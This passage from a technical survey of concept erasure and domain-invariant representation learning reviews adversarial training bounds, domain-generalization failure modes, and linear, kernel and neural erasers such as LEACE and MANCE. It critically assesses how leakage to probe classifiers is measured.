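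However, these attackers were tested on an ordinary network. Its training did not push it to remove the gender information that a simple classifier can use, so a simple classifier did almost as well as a deep one. Adversarial training does push an encoder to remove that information, but it may leave information that other kinds of classifiers can use. The COCO comparison therefore does little to justify testing an adversarial encoder with only one kind of probe.

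Wang and colleagues then trained the network adversarially, with an adversary attached to its last convolutional layer. A new four-layer attacker inferred gender from the COCO outputs with 64.9% accuracy, down from 70.5%. On imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 62.7%. The attackers' data contained equal numbers of men and women in both cases, so chance is 50%. Much of the remaining accuracy above chance on COCO comes from the labels themselves, because men and women appear with different objects. Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would reach 60.4% on a network with the same overall accuracy and purely random mistakes, which leaves 4.6 points that the adversary failed to remove. They also tried blacking out every person in the COCO images with a rectangle. The attacker still reached 64.0%, about the same as after adversarial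 training, but the network's score for naming objects fell from 53.8 to 41.8. With adversarial training, the score was 52.5.

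## Failures in domain adaptation, and which of them involve leakage

Developers usually notice that domain-adversarial training has failed when accuracy on the target domain is low, but low accuracy is weak evidence about what remains in the representation. The encoder may have hidden the domain completely but mixed up the classes. It may have made its training domains indistinguishable from each other but not from a new one. Or the adversary may have missed a difference between the domains that another classifier can detect, as happened in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets.

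### The bound behind domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training owes its usual justification to a bound on target error that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007, and which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) restate in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Let H be the family of label predictors that read the representation. With unlimited data, every h in H satisfies

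target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d_HΔH + J

The source error is easy to measure because the source examples have labels. The term d_HΔH is the H-divergence for the family of functions that each output 1 where two label predictors from H disagree and 0 elsewhere. J is the lowest sum of source and target error for any single predictor in H.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let h* be the predictor that reaches J. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target examples on which h and h* disagree.
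2. That share is at most the share of source examples on which they disagree, plus ½ · d_HΔH.
3. Wherever two yes-or-no predictors disagree, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to J. Suppose the source error is 3%, J is 2%, and the best classifier built from disagreements identifies the domain with 52% balanced accuracy. Then d_HΔH is 0.08, half of which is 4%, and the target error is at most 3 + 4 + 2 = 9%.

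The family HΔH is richer than H. If the label predictor is a threshold on one number, two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so the divergence depends on whether some interval contains a larger share of one domain than of the other. With the narrow and wide groups from earlier as the two domains, the interval from −1.36 to 1.36 contains 82.6% of the narrow group and 50.3% of the wide one, so the middle term of the bound is 0.32. A logistic adversary would output 50% for everyone here. An adversary as simple as the label predictor can therefore miss differences that matter even for domain adaptation.

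But the bound doesn't limit how well classifiers outside HΔH can identify the domain. A representation can have a low d_HΔH and a label predictor that works on the target, even if a more complex probe identifies the domain every time.

### Matched domains with crossed classes

The label loss lowers the first term of the bound, and the adversary is meant to lower the second. Neither controls J, because measuring it requires target labels. J also depends on the encoder, so training can raise it.

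Zhao and colleagues give an example where the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A predictor that assigns class 1 only to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier of any family can tell them apart and leakage is zero. But class 1 occupies the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target. At every point, a predictor is right about one domain and wrong about the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and J rises from 0 to 1. The predictor that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

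A different encoder could have avoided this by replacing each target input x with 2 − x. The target again spreads evenly between 0 and 1, but class 1 now occupies the upper half in both domains. This encoder has the same source error and adversary score as the bad one but makes no target errors. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that, in general, when the domains do not overlap, we need further assumptions to tell from the observed data whether the target error is the best or the worst possible.

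Large encoders can align two domains incorrectly in many more ways. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) considers an encoder of unlimited capacity and two domains with no inputs in common. Such an encoder can transform the target inputs arbitrarily, so matching the two distributions is a very weak constraint. With ten equally common digits, it could map the target digits onto the source digits in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without the adversary being able to tell the domains apart. Only one of these mappings is correct, and one chosen at random would get one digit in ten right on average. Shu and colleagues also found experimentally that low source error and low divergence in sufficiently deep layers did not imply high target accuracy.

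Practical encoders have less freedom, because the same weights process both domains and similar images tend to receive similar representations. Shu and colleagues add the constraint that decision boundaries should avoid regions dense with target data. They penalise unconfident predictions on target images, and predictions that change when the image changes very slightly. This discourages the encoder from splitting a cluster of similar images between classes, although it could still assign a whole cluster to the wrong class. A second training phase refines the predictor on target data alone. On the transfer from MNIST to photographs of house numbers, where Ganin and colleagues had failed, this method outperformed an earlier one by over 20%.

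Even careful matching of the source and target representations causes errors when class frequencies differ between the domains. Zhao and Gordon's limit on perfect erasure applies, with domains in place of demographic groups. If half of the source patients are ill but 90% of the target patients are, the error rates on the two domains must add up to at least 40%, although a predictor trained without the adversary might have classified every patient correctly.

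Zhao and colleagues prove another lower bound for this situation:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here in bits) between the label distributions of the two domains. D_Z is the same distance between their representations, and the bound applies when D_Z is no larger than D_Y. For the patients, perfect invariance makes D_Z zero, so the bound is about 7%, far below the 40% from Zhao and Gordon's limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. In their example of crossed classes, the bound is zero but the true sum is 100%.

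They then trained Ganin and colleagues' network on four transfers between the digit datasets MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (house numbers), in which the digits occur at different rates. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while source accuracy kept improving. Either the differing label frequencies or a gradual crossing of classes could explain the decline. Accuracy curves alone do not measure how much domain information the encoder had removed by then.

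*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured both target accuracy and domain leakage while varying the weight on an invariance penalty. It used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. As the weight increased, a probe for the domain became less accurate. Target accuracy rose until the weight reached 0.01, then collapsed. In this sweep, the representations that had the lowest target accuracy also leaked the least domain information to the probe.

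Developers can reduce this damage by accepting some leakage. Akuzawa and colleagues recommend keeping the domain information that the label implies, and they designed a method called AFLAC to do this. The encoder is trained to make the adversary's output equal to the frequencies of the domains *within the example's class*, rather than to fool the adversary. In a control version, the target is the overall frequencies of the domains, which amounts to full invariance. They compared both versions with an ordinary network and domain-adversarial training, on domains absent from training.

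| Dataset | Ordinary network | Domain-adversarial | Control version | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (images) | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| WISDM (wearable sensors) | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP (emotion in speech) | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

Allowing for the class added only 0.7 or 0.8 points over the control, not much more than the standard errors on the individual tests. But some severe failures don't show in the averages. For one actor in IEMOCAP, domain-adversarial training reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 47.2%, while AFLAC reached 74.3%.

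In concept erasure, crossed classes reduce utility but do not help a probe recover the concept. They are also easier to prevent than in domain adaptation, because the task labels usually cover both concept groups. An encoder that gave female nurses and male surgeons the same representation would increase the task loss. A post-hoc eraser fitted without task labels lacks this protection.

### Invariance that stops at the training domains

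In domain generalization, the developer has data from several training domains but none from the domain where the classifier will be used. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) devised a way to locate the source of the error on a new domain. They measure four error rates on the same frozen encoder and attribute each increase to a different failure. The last two columns give an invented example.

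| Error rate measured | Failure that raises it | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network on its training domains | It underfits the training data | 2% | 2 points |
| On the new domain, the best classifier fitted to that domain | The encoder does not separate the new domain's classes | 5% | 3 points |
| On the new domain, the best classifier fitted to all domains together | The classes lie in different places in different domains | 15% | 10 points |
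| On the new domain, the network's own classifier | Training chose a classifier that suits only the old domains | 40% | 25 points |

Galstyan and colleagues split domain information in a similar way. They train fresh classifiers to identify the domain, first among the training domains, then with the new domain included, and finally within each class. The crossed classes of Zhao and colleagues would appear only in the last measurement. The classifiers are linear, like the label predictor, because Galstyan and colleagues chose to ignore domain information that the label predictor could not decode. The scores could therefore miss a nonlinear leak.

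One of their two datasets was a version of Colored MNIST in which every domain gives each digit its own random "colour", a vector of 50 numbers. A network can classify the training digits by colour, but a new domain has different colours. Nearly all the methods, including domain-adversarial training, made the training domains indistinguishable to a linear classifier, but so did ordinary training with no penalty. The new domain remained easy to identify, and the error on it usually exceeded 80%. The error tended to be larger when the new domain was more distinguishable, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5.

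The exception was a penalty on the HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence. With a weight close to 1, it produced invariance across all the domains, and error on the new domain fell to 9%, the same as on the training domains. Stronger penalties made the representations collapse. Galstyan and colleagues then used the HSIC penalty to train networks of increasing width. The larger networks fitted the training data better, but their representations were less invariant between the training and test domains. A larger encoder may have more ways to satisfy the penalty on the training data alone. The experiment covers only one penalty and one synthetic dataset, so it does not establish that larger encoders would be worse against an adversary.

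The other dataset, Camelyon17, gave the opposite pattern. It contains 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. A linear classifier could not distinguish the new hospital any more easily than the training hospitals, so invariance carried over as far as this test could detect. But invariance did not correlate with the error. In the networks that performed well, the largest source of error was the encoder's failure to separate healthy tissue from tumours at the new hospital. This failure appeared after the first few epochs, when the representations had become more invariant.

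Galstyan and colleagues then froze an encoder that had learned from general photographs and trained only the label predictor. The encoder's representations made the hospitals easy to tell apart, but the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% when they trained the whole network in the ordinary way. The two encoders also differed in architecture and training data, so the difference in error can't be attributed to invariance alone, and Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear. The result still shows that a model can generalize well without hiding the domain.

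Adding more training domains may help with the failure on Colored MNIST. Deng and colleagues trained adversarial encoders on different numbers of domains and measured accuracy on a new domain. With 10 training domains instead of 4, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 95.6% on one kind of synthetic data and from 86.1% to 93.4% on another. With 6 instead of 3, it rose from 86.1% to 97.7% on their own version of Colored MNIST.

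Part of this gain may not come from the adversary. In the synthetic tests, each domain contributed 5,000 examples, so ten domains also supplied two and a half times as much data. On the first kind of synthetic data, a random forest with no invariance penalty improved from 79.4% to 89.0%. This was a larger gain than the adversarial encoder's, though the forest was still less accurate.

Deng and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new domains. Suppose training draws its domains at random, and every possible domain lies within an H-divergence of δ from some domain that has a probability of at least p. With enough data, and apart from small sampling terms,

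error on any new domain ≤ (2/p) · average training error + δ

If p is 0.1 and the average training error is 1%, the error on a new domain is at most 20% plus δ. This guarantee is loose, and because it concerns only the label, it doesn't limit how well a probe could identify the new domain.

These results suggest that concept erasure may fail when the data change, for example when an eraser fitted to web biographies is applied to job applications. The comparison is imperfect because Galstyan and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell a new hospital from the old ones, whereas an eraser meant to remove gender can succeed even if job applications remain distinguishable from biographies. A closer test would be to apply the eraser to labelled job applications and train a new gender probe on the result. Even a probe from the adversary's own family could succeed, because the adversary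 was not trained on signs of gender that occur only in job applications. More varied training data might prevent this, but a stronger adversary would not.

### Fresh and stronger discriminators

The remaining failure, in which the adversary can no longer identify the domain but another classifier can, is the closest to concept erasure. Target accuracy is a poor test for it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case. Researchers train an image classifier, freeze it, and append the domain label to each representation as four extra coordinates, one per domain. They fix the label predictor so that it ignores these coordinates. A linear probe can then identify the domain perfectly, while every class prediction stays the same.

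Benchmarks of domain-invariance methods mostly rank them by accuracy on new domains, so they do not settle whether the methods hide the domain either. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) was motivated by an earlier finding that carefully tuned ordinary training matches or outperforms the prominent methods on several benchmarks. That finding is a serious criticism of domain-adversarial training as a way to improve accuracy, but a method that fails to raise accuracy may or may not have hidden the domain well.

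Several researchers have tried to improve the discriminator itself. *An Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Model based on Dual-module Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that as the encoder improves, the discriminator gets worse at identifying the domain, which limits how much further the encoder can improve. It proposes adding a second network with its own discriminator and no gradient reversal, so that this network learns features that make the domains *easier* to tell apart. However, the discriminator would also get worse if the encoder had successfully removed the domain information. Only a new classifier trained on the frozen representations can distinguish successful removal from a weak discriminator.

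Kurmi, Bajaj and colleagues (2019) both strengthened the discriminator and ran such a check in *Curriculum based Dropout Discriminator for Domain Adaptation*. They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs, so every run uses a slightly different discriminator. The encoder has to fool many of these discriminators, but they don't have to be stored separately. In the main version, the number of discriminators sampled for each image grows during training.

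The growing set of discriminators was tested on Office-31, which contains 4,110 images of 31 kinds of object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital camera. Target accuracy, averaged over six transfers, was 68.8% without adaptation, 74.1% with the single discriminator of Ganin and Lempitsky, 78.3% with a fixed number of sampled discriminators, and 79.5% with the growing set. As the fixed number increased, accuracy rose and then fell, with the best value close to the number of classes.

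For the check, Kurmi and colleagues trained a new classifier to tell the domains apart and converted its error rate ε into the proxy A-distance, 2 · (1 − 2ε). The distance is 0 if the classifier is wrong half the time and 2 if it is never wrong. On the two transfers they examined, the distance was much smaller for the dropout method than for the single discriminator. A new classifier could therefore still separate domains that the single discriminator had supposedly aligned, and it separated them less well when the adversary was more varied.

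This result is more encouraging than Elazar and Goldberg's with ensembles, where adding adversaries did not consistently reduce leakage. One possible reason is that dropout keeps changing the adversaries, so the encoder cannot fit its features to a fixed set. The data, networks and tasks also differ, and no experiment has isolated the cause. The result also does not show whether other kinds of probe would find leakage in the features. Kurmi and colleagues mention a kernel support vector machine as an example of the classifier for the A-distance, but they did not compare several families. The whole collection has only 4,110 images, so a newly trained classifier could also easily miss a small leak.

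A successful alignment may not last if training continues. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) trained a network on MNIST and SVHN with a discriminator, called a critic, that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the domains. Training with the critic greatly reduced this distance and raised accuracy on the worse of the two domains. In a later experiment, a final round of supervised training improved accuracy further but made the representations less invariant. A developer who fine-tunes a model after erasing a concept runs the same risk, and should attack the final version as well.

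According to the same work, domain invariance has received considerably less attention than adaptation and generalization. Tests across classifier families, such as the naive Bayes check by Bethge and colleagues, are rarer still. An eraser needs a harder test, in which several families of probes are trained to recover the erased concept from the same finished representations. Domain adaptation research has produced very few such tests.

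## Erasers built against one probe family and tested with another

Post-hoc erasers are easy to test across probe families because the representations are frozen. A researcher can run an eraser once, save the result and train many kinds of probe on it. The most systematic such test, from 2022, pairs seven erasers with eight attackers. It extends the linear erasers, which also serve as baselines for later work.

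### How the linear erasers work

Let δ be the difference between the means of the two concept groups. The LEACE theorem shows that when the means are equal, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor under any convex loss, so a linear eraser only has to make δ zero.

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier, takes its weight vector w, and deletes that direction from every representation:

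x → x − (w · x / w · w) · w

INLP then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats. As Pont and Garth explain, each projection removes exactly the direction that the current classifier uses, and later rounds find directions that remain. One round is rarely enough because a good classifier gives less weight to noisy coordinates, so w usually does not point along δ. If two Gaussian groups have means that differ by (1, 1) and coordinate variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0.25). Deleting that direction leaves about half of the mean difference in place. With hundreds of dimensions, INLP may delete many directions before linear classifiers fail.

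R-LACE looks for the right direction at once, through a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss of the predictions θ · Px

Here θ is a linear classifier and P is a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions, often one. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is not a projection, so R-LACE also allows P to be any such average. For a binary concept and a single deleted direction, the best choice is δ, the only direction whose deletion makes the means equal.

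LEACE needs neither a game nor repeated training, because it computes its change directly from the data.

All three erasers can reduce main-task accuracy by similar amounts. Pont and Garth measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across combinations of task label and concept. On their version of Bias in Bios, it fell from 78.8% to about 59.5% with each eraser. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, it fell from 56.5% to 27.9% with INLP and to about 14% with the other two. They required each eraser to keep a linear probe's leakage below 10% on an adjusted scale, so these figures show only the effect of linear erasure.

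### The same game in kernel space

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel et al.) tested the optimistic hypothesis that some kernel has a feature space that captures gender completely, so that erasing gender there would defeat every nonlinear classifier.

They used GloVe vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers. They ranked the vocabulary along the direction from "she" to "he" and labeled the 7,500 words at the "she" end female-biased and the 7,500 at the "he" end male-biased. They trained on 7,350 of these words and tested on 4,500. Because a linear direction defined the labels, classifiers with every kernel scored above 99% on gender before erasure.

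The eraser plays R-LACE's game on the kernel features Φ(x) instead of on x. Some kernels have infinitely many features, so nobody can write down the direction w to delete or the classifier's weights θ. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that both players can restrict themselves to weighted sums of the training words' features without losing any locally optimal value of the game. After the deletion, the classifier gives a word z the score

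θ · Φ(z) − (θ · w)(w · Φ(z)) / (w · w)

and every dot product in this expression is now a sum of kernel values. This makes the game possible to compute but not practical. One evaluation over N words takes on the order of N⁴ steps, or about 3 quadrillion for 7,350 words. The game also lacks the convex structure that makes a minimax problem easy to solve.

The Nyström approximation solves both problems. It uses 1,024 reference points to build an approximate feature map, Φ̃, which gives each word a vector of 1,024 numbers. The dot products of these vectors approximate the kernel values, so the kernel game becomes R-LACE's linear game. The researchers ran it for 35,000 batches and kept the projection that most reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on validation data. The erasure worked in the approximate feature space, where a new linear classifier trained on the projected features scored 50.59%,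 against a majority baseline of 50.58%.

The projected features usually do not correspond exactly to any 300-number word vector, so the researchers trained a neural network f to turn the original vector x into a new one, f(x), while minimising

‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(f(x))‖²

The first term is small when the new vector's features resemble the erased ones, and the second is small when those features have almost no component left along the deleted direction. Across kernels and random starts, the relative reconstruction error averaged 1.81% and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%.

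In this last step, the network's input is the original vector, where gender is obvious, and its loss depends only on the features of the eraser's own kernel. Gender can therefore pass through in any form that barely affects those features.

### Kernel by kernel

The researchers trained fresh attackers on the new vectors. In the table below, "own kernel" means an attacker with the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The other attackers had fixed settings that differed from the erasers'. The two mixtures combine several kernels, with either learned or equal weights, and the neural network has one hidden layer of 128 units. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and most are averages over several eraser settings.

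| Eraser | Own kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Sigmoid | Learned mixture | Equal mixture | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 49 | 98 | 59 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
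| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 49 | 97 | 64 | 97 |
| Learned mixture | 69 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 57 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
| Equal mixture | 49 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 58 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |

No eraser gave useful protection against the neural network or the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace attackers. Ravfogel and colleagues rejected their hypothesis and concluded that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept remains an open problem. They write in their introduction that a kernel adversary can classify gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure, but the linear row of their results shows slightly lower accuracies of 93% to 98% for the successful attackers.

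The rows are also almost identical. The strong attackers did about as well against the nonlinear erasers as against the linear one, so the extra features added almost no protection. Results were similar on a test of how closely male and female first names associate with words for science and art. Every eraser, including the linear one, reduced the score from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75. The vectors otherwise changed little. Their correlation with human judgments of word similarity was 0.400 before erasure and at least 0.387 after it. Gaussian erasure of the biographies' BERT representations lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on profession from 76.9% to 74.2%.

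### What the theory explains

The transfer rule correctly predicts the partial success against linear attackers. The features of a polynomial kernel (γ x·y + α)^d with a positive constant α include rescaled versions of the linear features. Equalising the averages of all the kernel's features therefore equalises the means, and the linear attacker's accuracy fell to 55%.

The polynomial attacker's 98% is harder to explain. It used degree 3, as did half of the polynomial erasers. All degree-3 kernels with a positive constant can express the same functions, the polynomials up to degree 3, so approximation error in the strict sense cannot explain why this attacker succeeded against those erasers.

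The size of the features can explain the failure. The kernel scales each cubic feature by γ^1.5. The weakest erasers had γ = 0.05 and the attacker had γ = 0.5, so the attacker's cubic features were about 32 times as large. A classifier with the eraser's kernel would need weights about 32 times as large to match the attacker's use of a cubic pattern, which makes R about 32 in the transfer rule. Gender information too weak to matter in the eraser's features can therefore be easy to detect in the attacker's.

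The Gaussian kernel has a similar weakness. Equal averages of all its features would guarantee identical distributions, which would defeat every attacker. But the researchers scaled the word vectors to length 1, and for such vectors the kernel is proportional to

exp(2γ x·y) = 1 + 2γ(x·y) + 2γ²(x·y)² + …

At γ = 0.1, the quadratic term has a tenth of the linear term's weight, and the cubic term has less than a hundredth. This kernel is close to linear, so erasing with it left nearly as much of the concept as linear erasure did.

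The sigmoid attacker's results suggest that some of the apparent protection came from weak attackers. It scored 49% in every row, which surprised the researchers because the linear attacker did better. For vectors of about length 1, the sigmoid attacker's kernel, tanh(0.01 x·y), is almost exactly the linear kernel divided by 100, so the two attackers could learn practically the same functions. Yet on vectors from the sigmoid eraser, the linear attacker scored 65% and the sigmoid attacker scored 49%.

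The likely reason is that support vector machines, which the kernel attackers use, penalise large weights. When the features are tiny, this penalty dominates, and the classifier does little more than compare each word with the average of each group. This works well before erasure, but once the averages are equal, the classifier gives every word the same answer. With a baseline of 50.58%, always giving the less common answer scores 49.42%, which matches the many scores of 49% in the table.

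This casts doubt on the "own kernel" column too. The Gaussian eraser's average of 69% combines 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at γ = 0.15 and 89% at γ = 0.2. Degree-3 polynomial erasers range from 49% at γ = 0.05 to up to 93% at γ = 0.15. Erasers protected best against their own kernel at the settings where that kernel was the weakest attacker. The transfer attacker of each kernel type also had a larger γ than any eraser of that type, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a new family from that of a stronger attacker.

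The neural network's 97% does not depend on any of this. But it does not prove that 97% of the words would reveal their gender after a purely linear projection, because the linear eraser's vectors had also passed through the network that maps features back to words. LEACE gives cleaner evidence because it changes the vectors by a fixed linear formula, without a network.

### Moving representations against a retrained neural probe

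If neural networks defeat kernel erasers, an obvious response is to build the eraser from neural networks. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov did this in 2023 with IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection). IGBP trains a neural probe f whose output is positive for one group and negative for the other. It then moves every representation towards the boundary, where f = 0, with a Newton step:

x → x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

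IGBP moves each representation to the point where a linear approximation of the probe equals zero, then trains a new probe on the result and repeats. For a linear probe without a constant term, this step is INLP's projection. For a nonlinear probe, a single step can miss the boundary. For example, if the probe is f(x) = tanh(x) and the two groups are at 1 and −1, the step moves them to −0.81 and 0.81. The current probe now misclassifies every point, but a new probe with the opposite sign classifies them all correctly. IGBP therefore relies on repeated retraining.

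Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, also retrain a neural probe, but limit where the representations can move. They assume that natural representations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and that pushing them out of it damages other information. MANCE runs for 60 rounds:

1. A neural probe with 512 hidden units learns to predict the concept from the current representations. A new probe, trained from scratch, replaces it every eight rounds.
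2. For each representation, the probe's gradient gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
3. The method finds the nearest neighbours among the original representations and keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which those neighbours vary. Directions with more variation count for more.
4. It subtracts a multiple λ of the representation's component along the resulting direction. The move is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

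Frequent retraining addresses the main weakness of Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, which learned by small updates while its target kept moving.

Two variants apply simpler erasers first. MANCE+ starts with LEACE, and MANCE++ starts with LEACE followed by covariance matching. Covariance matching computes each group's covariance matrix, finds the two directions where the groups differ most, and deletes both. Despite its name, it does not make the covariances equal in every direction. In the earlier example of the narrow and wide groups, it would stop the leak by deleting the coordinate whose variance differs. It would also stop the leak from the four clusters, where men occupy two opposite quadrants and women the other two. The two directions in that case are the diagonals of the plane, so deleting them removes the whole plane and anything else encoded in it.

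Avitan and colleagues compared these methods on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. In each model, they separately erased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender in Bias in Bios, and the safety of a response, for a total of 39 settings. Each erasure was meant to preserve performance on a control task, such as predicting profession when gender is erased. The table gives results for erasures that lowered control-task accuracy by at most 3 points. "At baseline" means within 0.5 points of the baseline.

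| Eraser | Mean leakage | Settings at baseline, of those within budget |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 points | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 points | 4 of 38 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 8.9 points | 16 of 38 |
| MANCE | 2.0 points | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.0 point | 25 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 of 37 |

LEACE's 18.6 points, measured with no network between eraser and probe, confirm that much nonlinear information survives linear erasure. IGBP's 9.4 points show that training an eraser against neural probes does not guarantee success even against another neural probe.

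Avitan and colleagues credit MANCE's advantage to its restricted directions. They tested this with a variant of MANCE++ that follows the full gradient, and it left 9.8 points. But the variant also drops the limit on distance and uses a fixed λ of 29.3, the average from MANCE++, for every representation. In MANCE++, λ is large only when the component it multiplies is small. A fixed λ of 29.3 also multiplies large components, which reverses them and makes them 28 times as large. The variant may have failed because of these steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the directions.

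### Where the three concepts were encoded

The averages hide large differences between the concepts. These are the neural probe's mean accuracies over the 13 models, with a budget of 5 points for MANCE++:

| Concept | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After LEACE and covariance matching | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
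| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Avitan and colleagues write that linear methods already solve sycophancy, but LEACE alone does so in only four models. In Mistral-7B, the probe still identified sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE, and covariance matching then reduced this to the baseline of 55.1%. INLP left accuracy in the same model only 0.3 points above baseline.

"Linear" can describe either the map an eraser applies or the probes it protects against. INLP and covariance matching are linear maps that only delete directions. LEACE is guaranteed to work against linear probes and deletes only as much as that requires. A linear map can also remove nonlinear information if it deletes the directions that carry it. The sycophancy results suggest that, once the group means were equal, most of the information the probe could still use lay in two directions.

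For gender, covariance matching removed about a quarter of the leakage that LEACE had left, compared with about half for safety. The remaining gender signal could be spread over more than two directions, or consist of differences that covariances do not capture. The experiment does not show which, but either would make gender harder to erase by deleting a few directions. In Bias in Bios, gender is also correlated with profession, which the eraser had to preserve.

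These results describe what one kind of probe could find. They do not fully locate the concepts, and the model may not use the same directions when it writes an answer.

### How much a score of zero proves

MANCE erases with neural probes, and Avitan and colleagues also use them to score it. This is the mildest test of an eraser, because the new attacker comes from the same family as the adversary. Their tables, including those in the appendix, do not report attacks by kernel methods, decision trees or other families. They acknowledge that their figures are measurements under a fixed probe protocol, not guarantees. By comparison, Akbari and colleagues attacked their eraser, Obliviator, with random forests as well as neural networks.

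The scoring probe is also weaker than the one inside the eraser, with 128 hidden units instead of 512 and at most 200 training steps instead of 800. Some early tests of adversarial training had the same weakness. By contrast, Akbari and colleagues used networks with five hidden layers and kept the best of three runs.

One result in *MANCE* shows that this probe can miss a substantial leak. After LEACE, it scored exactly the baseline of 53.9% on Gemma-3-12B's gender representations. Covariance matching then deleted further directions from the same vectors, and a new probe scored 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed 6.7 points of leakage, give or take a point or two of sampling error. Its score suggests that it gave every biography the same answer, as the weak support vector machines probably did. After MANCE++, the gender score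 matches the baseline to three digits in most of the models, and some of those matches could have the same cause.

The choice of which round to report makes the scores look better still. For the iterative methods, Avitan and colleagues measured both leakage and control accuracy on the test data at each step, then reported the step within budget whose score was closest to the baseline. They used the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes. Each language setting had 2,400 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. If the true leakage were 2 points at each of 20 steps and the measurement errors were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one step scored within 0.5 points of the baseline. The steps share the same test examples, so the errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but it still favours the iterative methods over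 LEACE, which is scored only once.

Even without this selection, the test would be too noisy to support a claim of "within 0.5 points". By the earlier sample-size formula, a test on 2,400 balanced examples can reliably detect leakage only if it is about 2.5 points or more. Scores above and below the baseline also cancel in the mean of 0.0, such as +0.9 for safety in one model and −0.8 for sycophancy in another, and the mean excludes the two settings where no step stayed within budget. A fairer reading is that MANCE++ greatly reduces what a small neural network can recover. A few points of leakage may remain, and it is unknown how much could be recovered with a different probe family.

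The difference between the methods is better supported than the near-zero result for MANCE++. The probe recovers 18.6 points after LEACE and almost none after MANCE++, a gap much too large for selection to explain. There is also some reason to expect the protection to transfer partly to other classifier families, since neural networks can imitate a wide range of classifiers, whereas a kernel with a small γ can imitate few without very large weights. In earlier experiments, protection trained against neural adversaries partly carried over to a random forest. A direct test would choose the final round using validation data, then attack the representations with several families on new examples.

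Avitan and colleagues also tried to erase 40 attributes from CLIP representations of celebrity photographs, and the result depended on what the eraser had to preserve. When the controls were the five attributes least correlated with being male, MANCE++ reduced the leakage of that attribute to zero within the 3-point budget. When they were the five most correlated, such as wearing lipstick and having no beard, it left 37.3 points, the same as LEACE. INLP and IGBP did little better under the same budget, leaving 36.3 and 34.0 points. Each test used only 300 images, so the standard error is close to 3 points, but this is far smaller than the 37-point gap between the two MANCE++ results.

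## Erasers that minimise statistical dependence

An eraser trained against a classifier is limited by that classifier, which may belong to too small a family or fail to keep up as the representations change. Several recent methods avoid both problems by training the eraser without a classifier. They calculate how strongly the erased representation depends on the concept and adjust the eraser to lower that number.

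### Measuring dependence with kernels

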